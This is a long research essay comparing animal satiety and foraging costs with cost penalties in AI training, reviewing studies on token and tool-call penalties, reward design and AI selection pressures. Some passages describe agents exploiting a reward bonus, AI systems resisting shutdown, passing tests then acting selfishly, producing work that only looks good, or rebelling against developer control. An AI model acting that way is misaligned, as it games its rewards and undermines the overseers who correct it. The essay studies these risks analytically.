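A reward is badly designed if the policy that maximizes it does something the designer doesn't want. For comparison, Metoyer trained 20 agents that had no needs to satisfy and received a fixed bonus for every pick-up and door change. All 20 exploited the bonus, picking up the key about 297 times an episode and earning about 77 points. The goal was worth at most 1 point, so these agents had learned what their reward encouraged.

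The farmers with homeostatic needs and nearly all the agents with a reset had instead failed to learn what their reward encouraged, since they would have earned more by solving the task. The reward still had a small design fault, because the best policy used the reset once or twice an episode, but that policy also reached the goal.

An unlimited bonus should be replaced or limited, while a learner that misses the best policy may need a penalty on the tempting action or a different training method. Metoyer varied the penalty but kept nearly all the algorithm's other settings the same, including the one that encourages random exploration, so a better-tuned learner might have avoided the problem.

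Metoyer registered the predictions before most of the experiments and reported that 9 of 23 hypotheses failed, which makes the successful ones more credible. But the experiments covered only two small grid worlds and one algorithm, and Metoyer didn't calculate the reward for solving the task until after they were finished. The experiments provide no direct evidence about language models.

Animals' satiety signals are probably harder to falsify, partly because they come from several sources. In mice, signals from the gut soon correct a false expectation of food. Metoyer's agents had only one record of their needs, and the reset overwrote it.

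## The case that cost penalties in training work as natural costs do

Natural selection never favored moderation for its own sake. In the threshold model of Higginson and colleagues, the animal stops foraging only because foraging is dangerous, and it stores far more fat when foraging is safe. If costs alone can produce restraint in animals, a learner penalized for the resources it uses should also learn to stop.

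No one seems to have published the whole argument, but several people have made parts of it. *The Resource Frame* states the premise that every feature of an organism exists because it raised reproductive fitness, directly or as a by-product. *Laziness in AI*, a forum post, suggests that ordinary people rarely try to take over the world because they dislike hard work, and proposes giving an AI "harsh utility penalties" for working hard. A commenter adds that such an AI would prefer goals that take little energy, so if it valued smiling faces, it would speak kindly to people rather than wire up their facial muscles.

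Engineers have argued for the more technical parts of this case, though they write about efficiency rather than the pursuit of power. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, argue that because moving uses energy, natural selection would have favoured animals that move economically, and that the same pressure can shape a robot. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, find that language models overuse search engines and other tools when nothing penalizes them for it. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, explain this overuse by noting that extra exploration is rational when only the final answer counts.

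Suppose a language model earns 1 point for a right answer, and each web search halves its chance of being wrong. It is right half the time after one search and three quarters of the time after two. With no penalty for searching, another search always raises its expected score. If each search costs 0.02 points, the model should make a fifth search, which adds about 0.03, but not a sixth, which adds about 0.016. At 0.1 points a search, it should stop after three. The cost changes when the model should stop because it applies to searching but not to answering. Under the marginal value theorem, a flat cost did not change when a forager should leave a patch, because it applied everywhere.

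*Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) derives a stopping rule of this kind for agents that choose among tools. The agent compares the value of the next call with its cost. Agents can also learn such rules from experience. In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), trained agents left food patches roughly when the marginal value theorem prescribes, although they stayed somewhat too long, as most animals do in such studies.

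A designer also has an advantage over nature, because a penalty in the reward stays the same however plentiful the resource is during training, whereas an animal's costs fall in times of plenty.

### How the charge enters the reward

The simplest penalty is a fixed charge for every step. If R is the reward for the task, n the number of steps and c the charge, the agent's score is

R − c·n.

A charge for force has the same form. In Half Cheetah, the simulated running robot, it is 0.1 Σ τᵢ² at each step, where τᵢ is the torque at joint i. To charge for energy, Fu and colleagues multiplied each torque by the speed ωᵢ at which the joint turns, which gives the motor's power:

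r = r(movement) − 0.04 Σ τᵢωᵢ.

The movement term rewards the robot for staying upright and walking straight at a chosen speed.

For language models, the usual quantity is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model writes one at a time. Reasoning models write many of them before they answer. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, set a budget of B tokens and charge only for the excess. A response of L tokens scores

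R − λ · max(0, (L − B)/B),

where λ is the price. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a price of 0.5, a correct answer scores 1 at any length up to 2,000 tokens and 0.75 at 3,000.

The price then adjusts itself. After each batch of responses with average length L̄, the algorithm updates it:

λ ← λ + η(L̄/B − 1),

where η is a small step size. If responses run over budget on average, tokens become more expensive. If they fall under it, the price drops, possibly to zero, and training goes back to rewarding only correct answers. Liu and colleagues also cap the price so that a long correct answer still beats a short wrong one.

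*CLAUSE* (2025) trains agents that answer questions from a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. It sets separate penalties for how much of the graph the agents bring in, how many interaction steps they take and how many tokens they use, and shows that at the optimum the penalty per unit equals the extra accuracy that one more unit of that budget would bring. These penalties are less arbitrary than the 0.1 in Half Cheetah, although the designer still chooses the budgets. The penalty on a token depends on how scarce tokens are, much as a honeybee's loss from burning a calorie may depend on how much flying she has left.

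Wang and colleagues charge for tool calls by multiplying instead of subtracting. A response that uses m searches, where the limit is four, scores

R · cos(πm/(2m + 4)).

A correct answer therefore scores 1 with no searches, 0.87 with one, 0.71 with two and 0.5 with four. A wrong answer scores zero no matter how many searches it took.

### Robots that found their own gaits

Fu and colleagues trained a simulated version of a 12-kilogram four-legged robot at three target speeds, without examples of any gait, then ran the learned policies on the real machine. At 0.375 metres a second the robot learned to walk, moving one foot at a time. At 0.9 it learned to trot, with diagonal legs striking the ground together, and at 1.5 it learned to bounce, with all four feet off the ground for about half of each stride. Sheep and horses of comparable proportions change gait at similar relative speeds.

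The researchers compared the energy the simulated robot used per metre with that of a standard controller that follows pre-programmed footfalls.

| Gait and target speed | Trained with the energy charge | Standard controller |
|---|---|---|
| Walk, 0.375 m/s | 30.7 | 87.0 |
| Trot, 0.9 m/s | 41.2 | 77.2 |
| Bounce, 1.5 m/s | 90.7 | 93.9 |

Without the energy penalty, the robots tapped their feet so rapidly that a real machine's motors could have burned out. Even with it, all ten training runs on perfectly flat ground produced unstable gaits. But when the ground was slightly uneven, this one simple penalty replaced several that engineers usually write by hand, including those for slipping feet and jerky movement.

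This is good evidence that a cost in training can shape behaviour as metabolic cost may have shaped it in animals. But the evidence concerns how the robot moved, not how much it tried to get, because the designers had fixed the speed.

### Shorter reasoning

Liu and colleagues trained a small reasoning model with a budget of 2,000 tokens, then tested it on four sets of mathematics problems. Its average response fell by 52%, from 5,176 tokens to 2,462, and its accuracy fell from 51.1% to 50.3%. A second model wrote 71% less and lost about two percentage points of accuracy.

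The penalty caused only part of the shortening. The same training without it cut the first model's responses to 3,484 tokens, probably because the researchers cut off every response at about 4,000 tokens during training. The model also lost more accuracy than the averages show on the hardest test, a high-school competition called AIME, where its accuracy fell from 38.8% to 34.8%.

The model also wrote less in other subjects, producing 44% fewer tokens on tests of general knowledge, science and legal reasoning than a model trained without the penalty. Its accuracy on those tests was 31.7%, compared with 32.3% for the other model.

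Harsher rules can work too. *DLER* (2025) gives no reward to a response that exceeds a fixed length. Earlier attempts with this rule lost accuracy, which *DLER* attributes to poor training methods, not to the rule. With better methods, a model wrote over 70% fewer tokens and recovered the lost accuracy.

### Fewer tool calls

Wang and colleagues tested their reward on models that answer factual questions with a search engine. On one test, a model with 7 billion parameters made 3.3 searches per question when trained only for correct answers. When trained with the penalty, it made 1.04, or 68% fewer, and its accuracy fell only from 44.9% to 44.6%. On five other sets of questions not used in training, it made 50–68% fewer searches than the model trained without the penalty and was slightly more accurate on every set. A model with 3 billion parameters had fewer unnecessary searches to remove.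 It made only 1.7 searches per question without the penalty, and adding the same penalty reduced its accuracy from 40.3% to 35.5%.

Ye and colleagues used harder questions from the GAIA benchmark, which require web searches, programming and reading files. They first had a judge model review 221 attempts by two sizes of Qwen3.5, and 83% contained at least one tool call that the agent could have skipped or merged with another. They then estimated how many calls each training task needs. A correct answer scores 1 if it uses exactly this budget. Fewer calls raise the score to as much as about 1.5, and far more calls lower it towards 0.5. Because each call counts as a fraction of the task's budget, an extra call lowers the score less on a hard task than on an easy one.

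| Model (billions of parameters) | Calls per GAIA question, before and after | Correct answers, before and after | Calls on four other benchmarks, as a share of the original number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.3 → 5.0 | 27.5% → 31.9% | 48% |
| 9 | 8.3 → 3.4 | 40.2% → 39.8% | 23% |
| 27 | 10.7 → 5.2 | 51.3% → 57.4% | 35% |

None of the test questions appeared in training. More than half of the 9-billion-parameter model's saving came from attempts that had previously run to the limit of 20 calls, nearly all of which had failed. On the other four benchmarks, accuracy did not fall significantly for the smallest and largest models, but the 9-billion model did worse on all four. Most of those questions needed only two steps, so there was little waste to cut.

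Rewarding tool use has the opposite effect. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) describes a model that answered questions about images and received a bonus for calling a tool. Its tool use rose from about 20% of attempts to all of them, with only a modest gain in accuracy.

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, tested whether an agent can stay within a limit that changes from task to task. Their agents wrote programs to operate simulated apps and saw at every turn how many steps, tokens or tool calls remained. Seeing the budget had little effect by itself. The untrained 9-billion-parameter model completed only 37% of tasks within a budget of 36 steps, and a model trained on success alone used about the same amount whatever budget it was shown.

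Agents that lost reward for going over budget learned to plan, making about 1.9 tool calls per step when they had 10 steps and 1.5 or 1.6 when they had 32. The restraint also held for budgets not used in training, for harder tasks with unfamiliar apps, and for a different benchmark of personal-assistant tasks. This is the best support for the view that a penalty can teach a general habit of restraint and not just a fixed number of calls. But the agents generally used more steps and tokens when allowed more, so their restraint still depends on the budget a person sets.

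### Agents that learn to do nothing

In the example of the searching model, a penalty above 0.5 points would exceed the value of even the first search, so the model should never search. An agent can also stop acting when acting would be worth the penalty. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training can discourage a model from trying tools, so it learns to avoid tools before it learns when they help.

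Fu's robot went through a phase like this. Its reward gave 20 points for each metre per second of target speed and deducted 20 for each metre per second by which it missed the target, so a robot that stood still scored about zero. One that thrashed about without getting anywhere scored less, because it also lost points for the energy it used. Around update 500 of 15,000, the robot had learned to stand still. It then learned to trot at 0.9 metres per second, which scored 18 points, minus about 1.5 for energy.

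Some agents don't recover. When Ye and colleagues retrained the 27-billion-parameter model with a version of Wang's reward that compares each attempt with the model's own shortest correct one, it fell to 0.01 calls per attempt after about 300 training steps. The comparison point shifts as the model makes fewer calls, so the reward keeps pushing it to make fewer still. The training method also learns from differences among several attempts at the same question. Once none of the attempts makes any calls, they all receive the same penalty, and the model gets no information about whether searching would have been better.

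Liu and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they penalized length at a constant rate, which rewarded the model for every token it saved below the budget. Its responses quickly became extremely short and useless, so their final formula penalizes only tokens beyond the budget.

The reply is that these are faults in the design of the penalty, and a designer can correct them. Wang and colleagues first added the tool reward to the reward for correctness, and found that the model could score better by making fewer calls without answering correctly. Multiplying the two rewards removed that incentive. In *Act Wisely*, Yan (2026) describes a model that learned to solve tasks before it learned to limit its tool calls, and it ended up making far fewer calls with higher accuracy. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) penalizes only the calls beyond 1.5 times the number a task needs, so a four-call task has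 a budget of six.

Ye and colleagues went further by giving the learner one successful attempt at each task to compare with its own, and by adding a penalty for evidence that an attempt failed to gather. A model that makes no calls and finds nothing receives the same penalty as one that uses its whole budget and finds everything. None of their models collapsed. The penalty for missing evidence is roughly equivalent to the starvation an animal would face if it stopped foraging.

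Lamb and colleagues compared a rule that gave zero to any attempt that went over budget with one that gave −1. Agents under the harsher rule generally kept to their budgets better, but their success within budget fell further short of the best method, by an average of 6.0 percentage points instead of 3.3. The researchers suggest that the harsher rule made agents hesitant near the limit.

### Cutting the steps that matter

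An agent under pressure to be brief may drop the checks that catch its mistakes. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that applying the same penalty to every reasoning step severely reduced accuracy on hard problems such as those in AIME. The judge model classed as necessary 21% of the calls that Ye's most economical 9-billion-parameter model stopped making.

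Researchers have responded by applying the penalty more selectively. *Stepwise Penalization* shifts it towards steps that matter little to the answer. This shortened responses to 3,486 tokens, from 4,676 with an evenly spread penalty, at the same accuracy. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) penalizes a model for re-examining its own work, but less so on complex problems. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a method that estimates a question's difficulty from how often the model gets it right, then penalizes length more on easy questions. *AdaTIR* (2026) also adapts its penalty to difficulty. It cut tool calls by 44% on the 2024 AIME while accuracy rose by 6.6 points, though on a 30-question test that is only two more right answers.

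These methods can protect a check only if the reward reflects its value. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a check corrects the answer in one case out of a hundred. The check adds 0.01 points on average, so if the penalty for running it is 0.02, the model should skip it, even if the mistake it would have caught is disastrous. The designer can fix this by penalizing that mistake more heavily, but only if they know about it beforehand. Nearly all the experiments used questions whose answers a computer can mark.

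The evidence is also mixed on whether brevity makes models less safe. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) cites some studies in which longer reasoning improved safety by letting the model correct itself, and others in which the long reasoning was less safe than the answer.

### Would anyone build a lazy AI?

The website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has two pages on the proposal to make AI lazy, *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* and *Can we just make it lazy?*. One objection there is that companies won't make lazy AI because it is less profitable. This is too hasty as an objection to cost penalties. Penalties save companies money, and in several of these experiments the model also became more successful. According to Lamb and colleagues, the developers of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash already train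 with penalties on resource use. The objection has more force against a penalty heavy enough to limit ambition. Agents that used more resources in Lamb's experiments generally solved more tasks, so companies have much less reason to cut useful effort than to cut waste.

The other objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI any disposition that will reliably last, and If Anyone Builds It adds that robust laziness looks especially hard to instill. The experiments address this objection only for modest changes of setting. Models that learned to be economical on one set of questions stayed economical on others, and agents kept to budgets they had never seen, but these were mostly small models doing tasks much like the ones they had trained on.

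## The case that animal restraint depends on features training lacks

A training penalty can make an AI agent stop searching early, much as a hawk overhead can make an animal stop foraging early. A designer chooses the size of the training penalty, such as 0.02 points for each search, but selection acts on the whole animal, so energy, danger and time all count by their effect on survival and reproduction.

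### One currency for food and danger

McNamara, Houston and Collins, in *Optimality Models in Behavioural Biology*, illustrate this with a vole that can stay under cover or come out for food. They compare the two options by the vole's reproductive value, V, which is the number of surviving offspring it can expect from now on, given its energy reserves. If a predator kills a vole in the open with probability z, the vole should come out when

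V(fed) − V(unfed) > z · V(fed).

The left side is the number of offspring the meal adds, and the right side is the chance of dying multiplied by the number of offspring the vole would lose.

Suppose a hungry vole can expect 2 offspring if it stays in and 3 if it comes out to eat and survives. It should come out whenever the risk of being killed is below one third. A well-fed vole might expect 3.9 offspring without the meal and 4 with it, so it should come out only if the risk is below 2.5%. The well-fed vole should accept less than a tenth as much danger because food is worth less to it and its life is worth more.

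Biologists can measure such exchange rates. In *A Determination of the Energetic Equivalence of the Risk of Predation*, Abrahams and Dill (1989) let ten guppies spread themselves between two feeders, one of them dangerous, and used the split to calculate how much extra food would make up for the danger. When they added that much, similar numbers of fish used each feeder, though males responded less than females. The rate also varied with food level. Danger affected females most at intermediate levels, which is where it affected males least. Abrahams and Dill attributed this to differences in how the two sexes live and reproduce.

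Economists need a single scale for things as different as money, the risk of death and a clear conscience, and they use utility. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (Glimcher, 2002) quotes a passage in which the biologist John Maynard Smith calls utility somewhat artificial and Darwinian fitness a "natural and genuinely one-dimensional scale".

A designer who sets rewards is in the same position as the economists. An artificial vole might get 1 point for a meal and lose 2 for getting caught. Those rewards are exactly right for a hungry vole, but a well-fed vole that followed them would come out to feed at a 10% risk of being caught and lose 0.3 offspring per trip on average. Homeostatic rewards can make food worth less to a full agent, but the designer still has to decide how much less, and to account for a full agent having more to lose.

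### When the designer gets the rate wrong

*AgensFlow* (2026), a system that coordinates several AI agents, scores each run by its quality, from 0 to 1, minus 0.3 times its token use, as a fraction of an 8,000-token cap, and 0.15 times a penalty for retries and failures. Using all 8,000 tokens therefore lowers the score as much as a 0.3 drop in quality. That may be sensible for some tasks and absurd for others, but the formula has no term for the purpose of the answer.

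A penalty that is far too low can look reasonable. Suppose a self-driving car earns 10 points for arriving, loses 90 for crashing and gets nothing for staying parked. At a crash risk of 10%, the expected gain and loss are both 9 points, so a car that maximizes its expected score would set out on any trip with a lower risk. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) calculated break-even points like this for published reward functions. Even under the most cautious of these functions, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk teenage drivers would score better by driving than by staying parked.

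Leaving a cost out is worse, because the agent is then indifferent to it. An agent that is penalized for searches but not for tokens has reason to write any number of tokens to avoid one search. Knox and colleagues list some of the things a driving reward would have to cover: time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, pollution and the interests of people outside the car. They found no research on how to measure whether one reward function serves all these people better than another. In practice, designers adjust the reward after seeing how the trained car behaves.

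*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows how these adjustments accumulate in driving. The simplest safety term subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for any collision. Other versions vary the amount with the car's speed or with what it hits, such as a pedestrian, another vehicle or a fixed object. All of these ignore risky driving that doesn't end in a collision, so some researchers add a term for the distance to the nearest vehicle.

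A model can also learn to give up if training doesn't penalize quitting, as the models that learned to stop searching did. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds a penalty for wrong answers that leave much of the budget unspent, because a controller penalized only for going over budget could avoid the penalty by quitting questions it hadn't solved.

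Developers also have to choose the form of the penalty. Lamb and colleagues compared eleven ways of rewarding agents that had a budget, and none was best by every measure. The fixed penalty of −1 for overspending was generally best at keeping agents within budget, but a smooth penalty that grew with the overspend most often gave the highest success at any one budget. Developers have to decide which of these results matters more, whereas among voles the strategy that leaves more descendants spreads without anyone choosing it.

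### How each process corrects its mistakes

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026) argues that the difference lies in what happens to errors. Animals have inner tests that stand in for natural selection, which the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Like reward functions, these tests are proxies, and they sometimes fail. But Heylighen points out that selection removes organisms whose tests fail systematically, and that over time evolution has added more tests that back one another up. A bad reward function, by contrast, stays in use until a person notices the problem.

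Heylighen also denies that animals add everything up into one number. Taste, pain, fear and hormones each act on their own part of the problem. This qualifies the argument about currency without refuting it. Fitness determines which strategies succeed over generations, but an individual animal is restrained by a set of separate mechanisms that served fitness in the past.

Animals' internal exchange rates track fitness only under familiar conditions. Many birds prefer to incubate the largest egg, which presumably works well in the wild, but experimenters can get them to sit on objects too big to be eggs. An animal with unlimited food still follows an exchange rate shaped by the dangers its ancestors faced, and it may grow dangerously fat. A designer can change a weight in a reward function in an afternoon, whereas selection needs generations and many deaths to adjust an animal's exchange rate.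 Knox and colleagues suggest pricing every term of a driving reward in money, as a partial substitute for the single scale that fitness provides in nature.

Cost penalties may still work, but the argument from currency implies that a penalty is only as good as its designer's knowledge of what the agent's actions cost. That is a serious limit for an agent that works in many different settings.

### Limits that come from outside

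The second part of the case is that much apparent moderation is only the effect of external limits. Bacteria and plants have no internal signal that they have enough. A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes would have about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> descendants in a day, with a mass of several thousand tonnes, but the food runs out first. Plants spread until they meet shade, drought, grazers or other plants.

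Satiation limits how much an animal eats in one meal, but a population keeps growing until hunger, disease, predators or rivals check it. A mouse that stops eating when it is full still turns the food into pups, which also eat. If ten mice become a hundred, they eat ten times as much food, even though each mouse stops when it is full.

Several of the animals already described also owe their moderation to their surroundings. For example, the simulated forager stores far more fat once foraging is safe, and the hyenas usually kill few gazelles mainly because gazelles run away. On this view, an animal usually turns out to have little restraint of its own once food is safe or easy to get.

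The 1957 hens stayed at a modest weight on unlimited feed, which is the best evidence against taking this argument too far. Animals do have internal restraints, but they evolved partly because of outside pressure.

The distinction matters for AI because a penalty on each agent works like satiation. It can teach an agent to use fewer tokens on a task, but it doesn't limit how many copies of the agent people run or how many tasks they give it. A limit on total use would have to come from whoever controls the money and the computers.

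### Drives that training may not supply

Even if outside pressure accounts for much of animals' restraint, the engineer Eric Drexler argues in *The Resource Frame* that an AI system with no predators and no hunger isn't bound to take everything. He reasons that animals need restraints because they have drives, and training supplies neither the restraints nor the drives.

Every organism alive today descends from ancestors that all survived long enough to reproduce, and everything else an animal does depends on that. Training and developers select AI systems for usefulness, not for whether a particular system continues to exist, and a model can answer questions well without wanting more computers.

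Drexler accepts that AI systems can be acquisitive. Language models learn from the writing of people who value money, power and their own survival, and the right context can bring those patterns out. Drexler calls this the mimicry channel and thinks such learned patterns are easier to change than an organism's drives. People can also build acquisitive systems on purpose, for profit or other reasons. Drexler also accepts Bostrom's thesis that nearly any final goal makes resources useful, provided the system acts on a final goal and doesn't just reason about one.

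The essay's argument is weakest on reinforcement learning in an environment, which can also produce goal-directed behaviour, a point made in a footnote. The agent that kept collecting surplus keys learned to do so from a reward for opening boxes, without ancestors that competed to survive or human writing to imitate. Many language models now train on long tasks that require tools and resources, so reinforcement learning may matter as much as imitation.

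Heylighen goes further than Drexler, arguing that nothing in the pressures or algorithms that shape AI would induce a desire for power. If a data centre lost electricity, the model would stop, and the staff would have to restore the supply. Collecting surplus keys is far from desiring power, but it shows that "nothing" is too strong.

Heylighen and Drexler both worry instead that developers select AI systems for pleasing people, and that a system can do harm by succeeding at that. Heylighen mentions chatbots that have encouraged users' delusions, and Drexler compares the danger to social media that maximizes engagement. For large projects, Drexler recommends dividing the work so that some systems propose plans, people choose among them, and other systems carry out tasks with limited authority and resources. These limits are again external, so they would hold whether or not the systems had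 any restraint of their own.

### Selection among AI systems

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks expects natural selection to produce the missing drives. In a 2023 paper, he argued that AI systems will meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: they differ from one another, new versions resemble old ones, and people copy some far more than others. Companies and armies under pressure from rivals will adopt whatever works best. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks it, and an agent that is hard to switch off is more likely to keep running. Selfishness here means behaviour that spreads the system at people's expense, whether or not the system intends it.

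Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support this forecast. Dog breeding satisfies all three, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people kill aggressive dogs or don't let them reproduce. Selfishness in animals comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses the parents, whereas people still choose which AI systems to build, copy and withdraw. Developers also borrow from rivals and redesign systems in large steps, which weakens the lines of descent that natural selection depends on. Boudry and Friederich call such systems domesticated, but stress that this doesn't mean safe, since people also bred fighting dogs.

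Hendrycks had anticipated the comparison. He argues that calling AI development artificial selection changes little, because developers who have to keep up with competitors select whatever keeps them competitive. Boudry and Friederich answer that airlines also compete, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators demanded it. They admit that AI is harder to regulate, since it can fail in so many ways and its workings are obscure, though breeders shaped animals and crops for centuries without understanding genes.

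The two sides also disagree about deception. A capable system might behave well in tests and selfishly afterwards, which would make the breeder's selection fail. Boudry and Friederich object that such a system must already be selfish, so selection can't have made it selfish. This is a fair objection to Hendrycks's explanation of where selfishness comes from, but it is less reassuring in practice, because training could instill the initial selfishness as a habit.

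### What breeders do without meaning to

Domestic breeding is a less reassuring comparison than Boudry and Friederich suggest. By selecting for growth, chicken breeders unintentionally weakened satiety, so guided selection preserves such a limit only if the breeder monitors it.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) produced a similar effect in AI agents. The experiment replaced agents that went bankrupt with new ones, each given an altered copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents. In a comparison condition, the copied agent was chosen at random. The agents under selection developed undesirable traits that nobody had rewarded directly, because those traits changed together with profitable ones. The experiment was designed to show this effect, so it demonstrates that the effect is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is. The simulation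 also had nobody removing badly behaved agents, as a careful breeder would.

Whether AI systems evolve to behave well towards people may depend on how accurately people can reward those that do. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI lineages for which behaving well towards people slows reproduction, while people can repair or fund the systems whose behaviour they like. Selection favours good behaviour only if people direct that help with a minimum accuracy, above which a mixture of helpful and self-directed behaviour can do best over the long run.

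Whether rewards favour good behaviour can depend on how accurately people judge it. Suppose that good behaviour reduces a system's number of copies by 10%, and that people add 20% of the original number to every system they judge to be well behaved. If they judge correctly 80% of the time, well-behaved systems gain 6% on average and the others gain 4%. If they judge correctly 70% of the time, well-behaved systems gain 4% and the others gain 6%. At 75%, both gain 5%.

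If AI systems "go feral", copying themselves and competing for computing power without supervision, Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the results could be very dangerous. In an intermediate case between today's and that one, AI systems design their successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that people will control this at first by deciding which systems get computing resources. Boudry and Friederich think the process would not be blind even later, because a highly intelligent system would plan its own development. But such a system would choose successors that suit its own goals, and if it had already learned to gather more than it needs, it would have no obvious reason to remove that habit from them.

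## Do the returns on acquisition level off?

A cost makes an agent stop acquiring something only if the next unit eventually becomes worth less than it costs. People who expect cost penalties to restrain AI systems as natural costs restrain animals usually assume that this point will come. Their opponents doubt that it will for the things an AI system might gather.

Suppose that x units of something bring an agent a benefit of

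100x / (x + 10)

and that each unit costs 2.5. The first 10 units bring 50 points, the next 10 bring about 17, and no amount can bring more than 100. These are saturating returns, benefits that grow ever more slowly and approach a ceiling. The next unit is worth 1,000/(x + 10)², which falls to 2.5 when x reaches 10. The agent should stop there, with a benefit of 50 and a cost of 25.

Now suppose every unit brings a benefit of 3, however many the agent already has. At the same cost of 2.5 per unit, the agent gains 0.5 on each one, including the millionth, so the cost doesn't limit how much it acquires.

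| Cost per unit | Best amount with saturating returns | Best amount at 3 points a unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | No limit |
| 0.1 | 90 | No limit |
| 2.5 | 10 | No limit |
| 3.5 | About 7 | None |
| 10 | None | None |

With a flat cost per unit, the agent with steady returns acquires either nothing or as much as it can. A flat cost can make the agent with saturating returns stop at a moderate amount, but if units are free, even that agent gains a little from each one and has no reason to stop. A rising cost can limit the agent with steady returns too. If each unit cost 0.01 more than the last, starting from 2.5, that agent would stop at about 50.

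### Food, money and computing power

The gains from food level off. Even an energy maximizer can eat only what its gut will hold and its body can digest and use in a day. Surplus energy becomes fat, and each extra unit of fat gives less protection against starvation while adding danger. Food stored outside the body escapes some of these limits, which is why a willow tit hides far more than it could carry, but theft and rot still reduce the value of a large hoard.

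Money and computing power don't weigh their owner down. They also have many uses, so a company with all the computers it needs for one product can rent out the rest or start a second product. Both can also be used to get more. Money earns interest, and extra computers can run more copies of an agent that earns money, so the next unit may become easier to acquire as the total grows, and the same can be true of influence.

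Whether returns level off depends on the agent's goal. A model answering one question soon gains little from another search, because its answer is already almost certainly right, but an agent trying to make as many paperclips as possible can turn every extra dollar into more paperclips. Since a designer can't make money less useful in general, several researchers have proposed building a limit into the agent's goal.

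### Goals that an agent can overshoot

Roland Pihlakas argues that an AI's goals should work like body temperature, where too much is as bad as too little. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta) applies this to goals with a natural range, and recommends diminishing returns for open-ended goals such as business objectives. Pihlakas expects goals with a natural range to lower the stakes, because an agent already in the right range gains nothing from extreme action. Homeostatic reinforcement learning has a similar property, since an agent's total reward from relieving its needs can't exceed the drive it started with.

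Having several goals can also keep an agent from putting all its effort into one, provided the designer doesn't simply add up the scores. Suppose an agent has ten units of effort to divide between two goals, and each unit earns 1 point on the first or 1.1 on the second. To score highest, it should put all ten into the second. If the points instead depend on the logarithm of the effort, with the same weights, the best split is about 4.8 and 5.2. Pihlakas and his co-authors suspect that developers train language models with simple weighted sums, which would favour neglecting one goal. They cite a 2022 paper from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, that combined helpfulness and harmlessness scores in this way. They have not tested whether such sums cause models to neglect goals.

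A goal set as a range limits the result the agent wants but not the resources it may use to get there. An agent that must keep a building between 20 and 22 degrees has no use for 30 degrees, but it could benefit from a second power supply, and from a third in case the second failed.

### Paying an AI what it cheaply wants

In Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), Alex Mallen proposes that developers satisfy an AI's unintended desires when they are easy to satisfy, as long as the developers don't catch the AI undermining their control. For instance, a model trained on scores may come to want high scores for their own sake. Developers could satisfy this desire by, for example, calculating a training update from a perfect score and never using the updated model.

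Mallen compares these desires to hunger, which doesn't make anyone a bad person but can lead almost anyone to steal. A hungry dog may obey better than a full one while the trainer is watching and handing out the food. It is less reliable when the trainer can't see it or when it is near a spilled bag of food. Much of the work people want from advanced AI, such as safety research, is hard to check, so a model hungry for a good score may produce work that only looks good.

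To find the right payment, developers would give the AI a real task and a choice between a guaranteed payment and a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. They would adjust the payment until the AI was indifferent between the two, then pay that amount throughout deployment. If all its desires are of this cheap kind, the AI should rebel only when its chance of success exceeds 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep paying. If it is 95% confident, the threshold is about 94%.

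This depends on learning what the AI wants, which Mallen considers the biggest obstacle. When Mallen tried a version of the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, offering donations to charity, the model generally denied having such preferences. The denials may have been accurate, or the model may have treated having such preferences as shameful.

A satisfied AI might also put in less effort, if the desire for a high score was what kept it trying after its code had failed the tests ten times. Mallen thinks a little further training could restore the effort, but worries that this would cause "hedonic adaptation", after which no reward that is easy to provide would satisfy the AI. Limiting what an AI wants can therefore conflict with getting it to work hard.

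The most serious difficulty is that satisfying an AI's easily met desires leaves its other desires in place. If 90% of its unwanted motivation is a wish for high scores and 10% is a wish for power, satisfying the first leaves the second as the main unwanted motivation, though the AI would still have its payments to lose. Similarly, a squirrel that is full can go on hoarding. Mallen doesn't expect the method to restrain an AI vastly more powerful than humanity, and recommends it mainly for earlier systems whose help people need.

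### Making each extra dollar worth less

Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, written for the research organization Forethought, propose training AI systems to value each extra dollar or computer less than the last. They suggest aiming for

u(w) = 1 − e<sup>−0.01w</sup>,

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and u is how much it values that wealth. At $100 the AI has 63% of the most it could ever get, and at $500 it has more than 99%.

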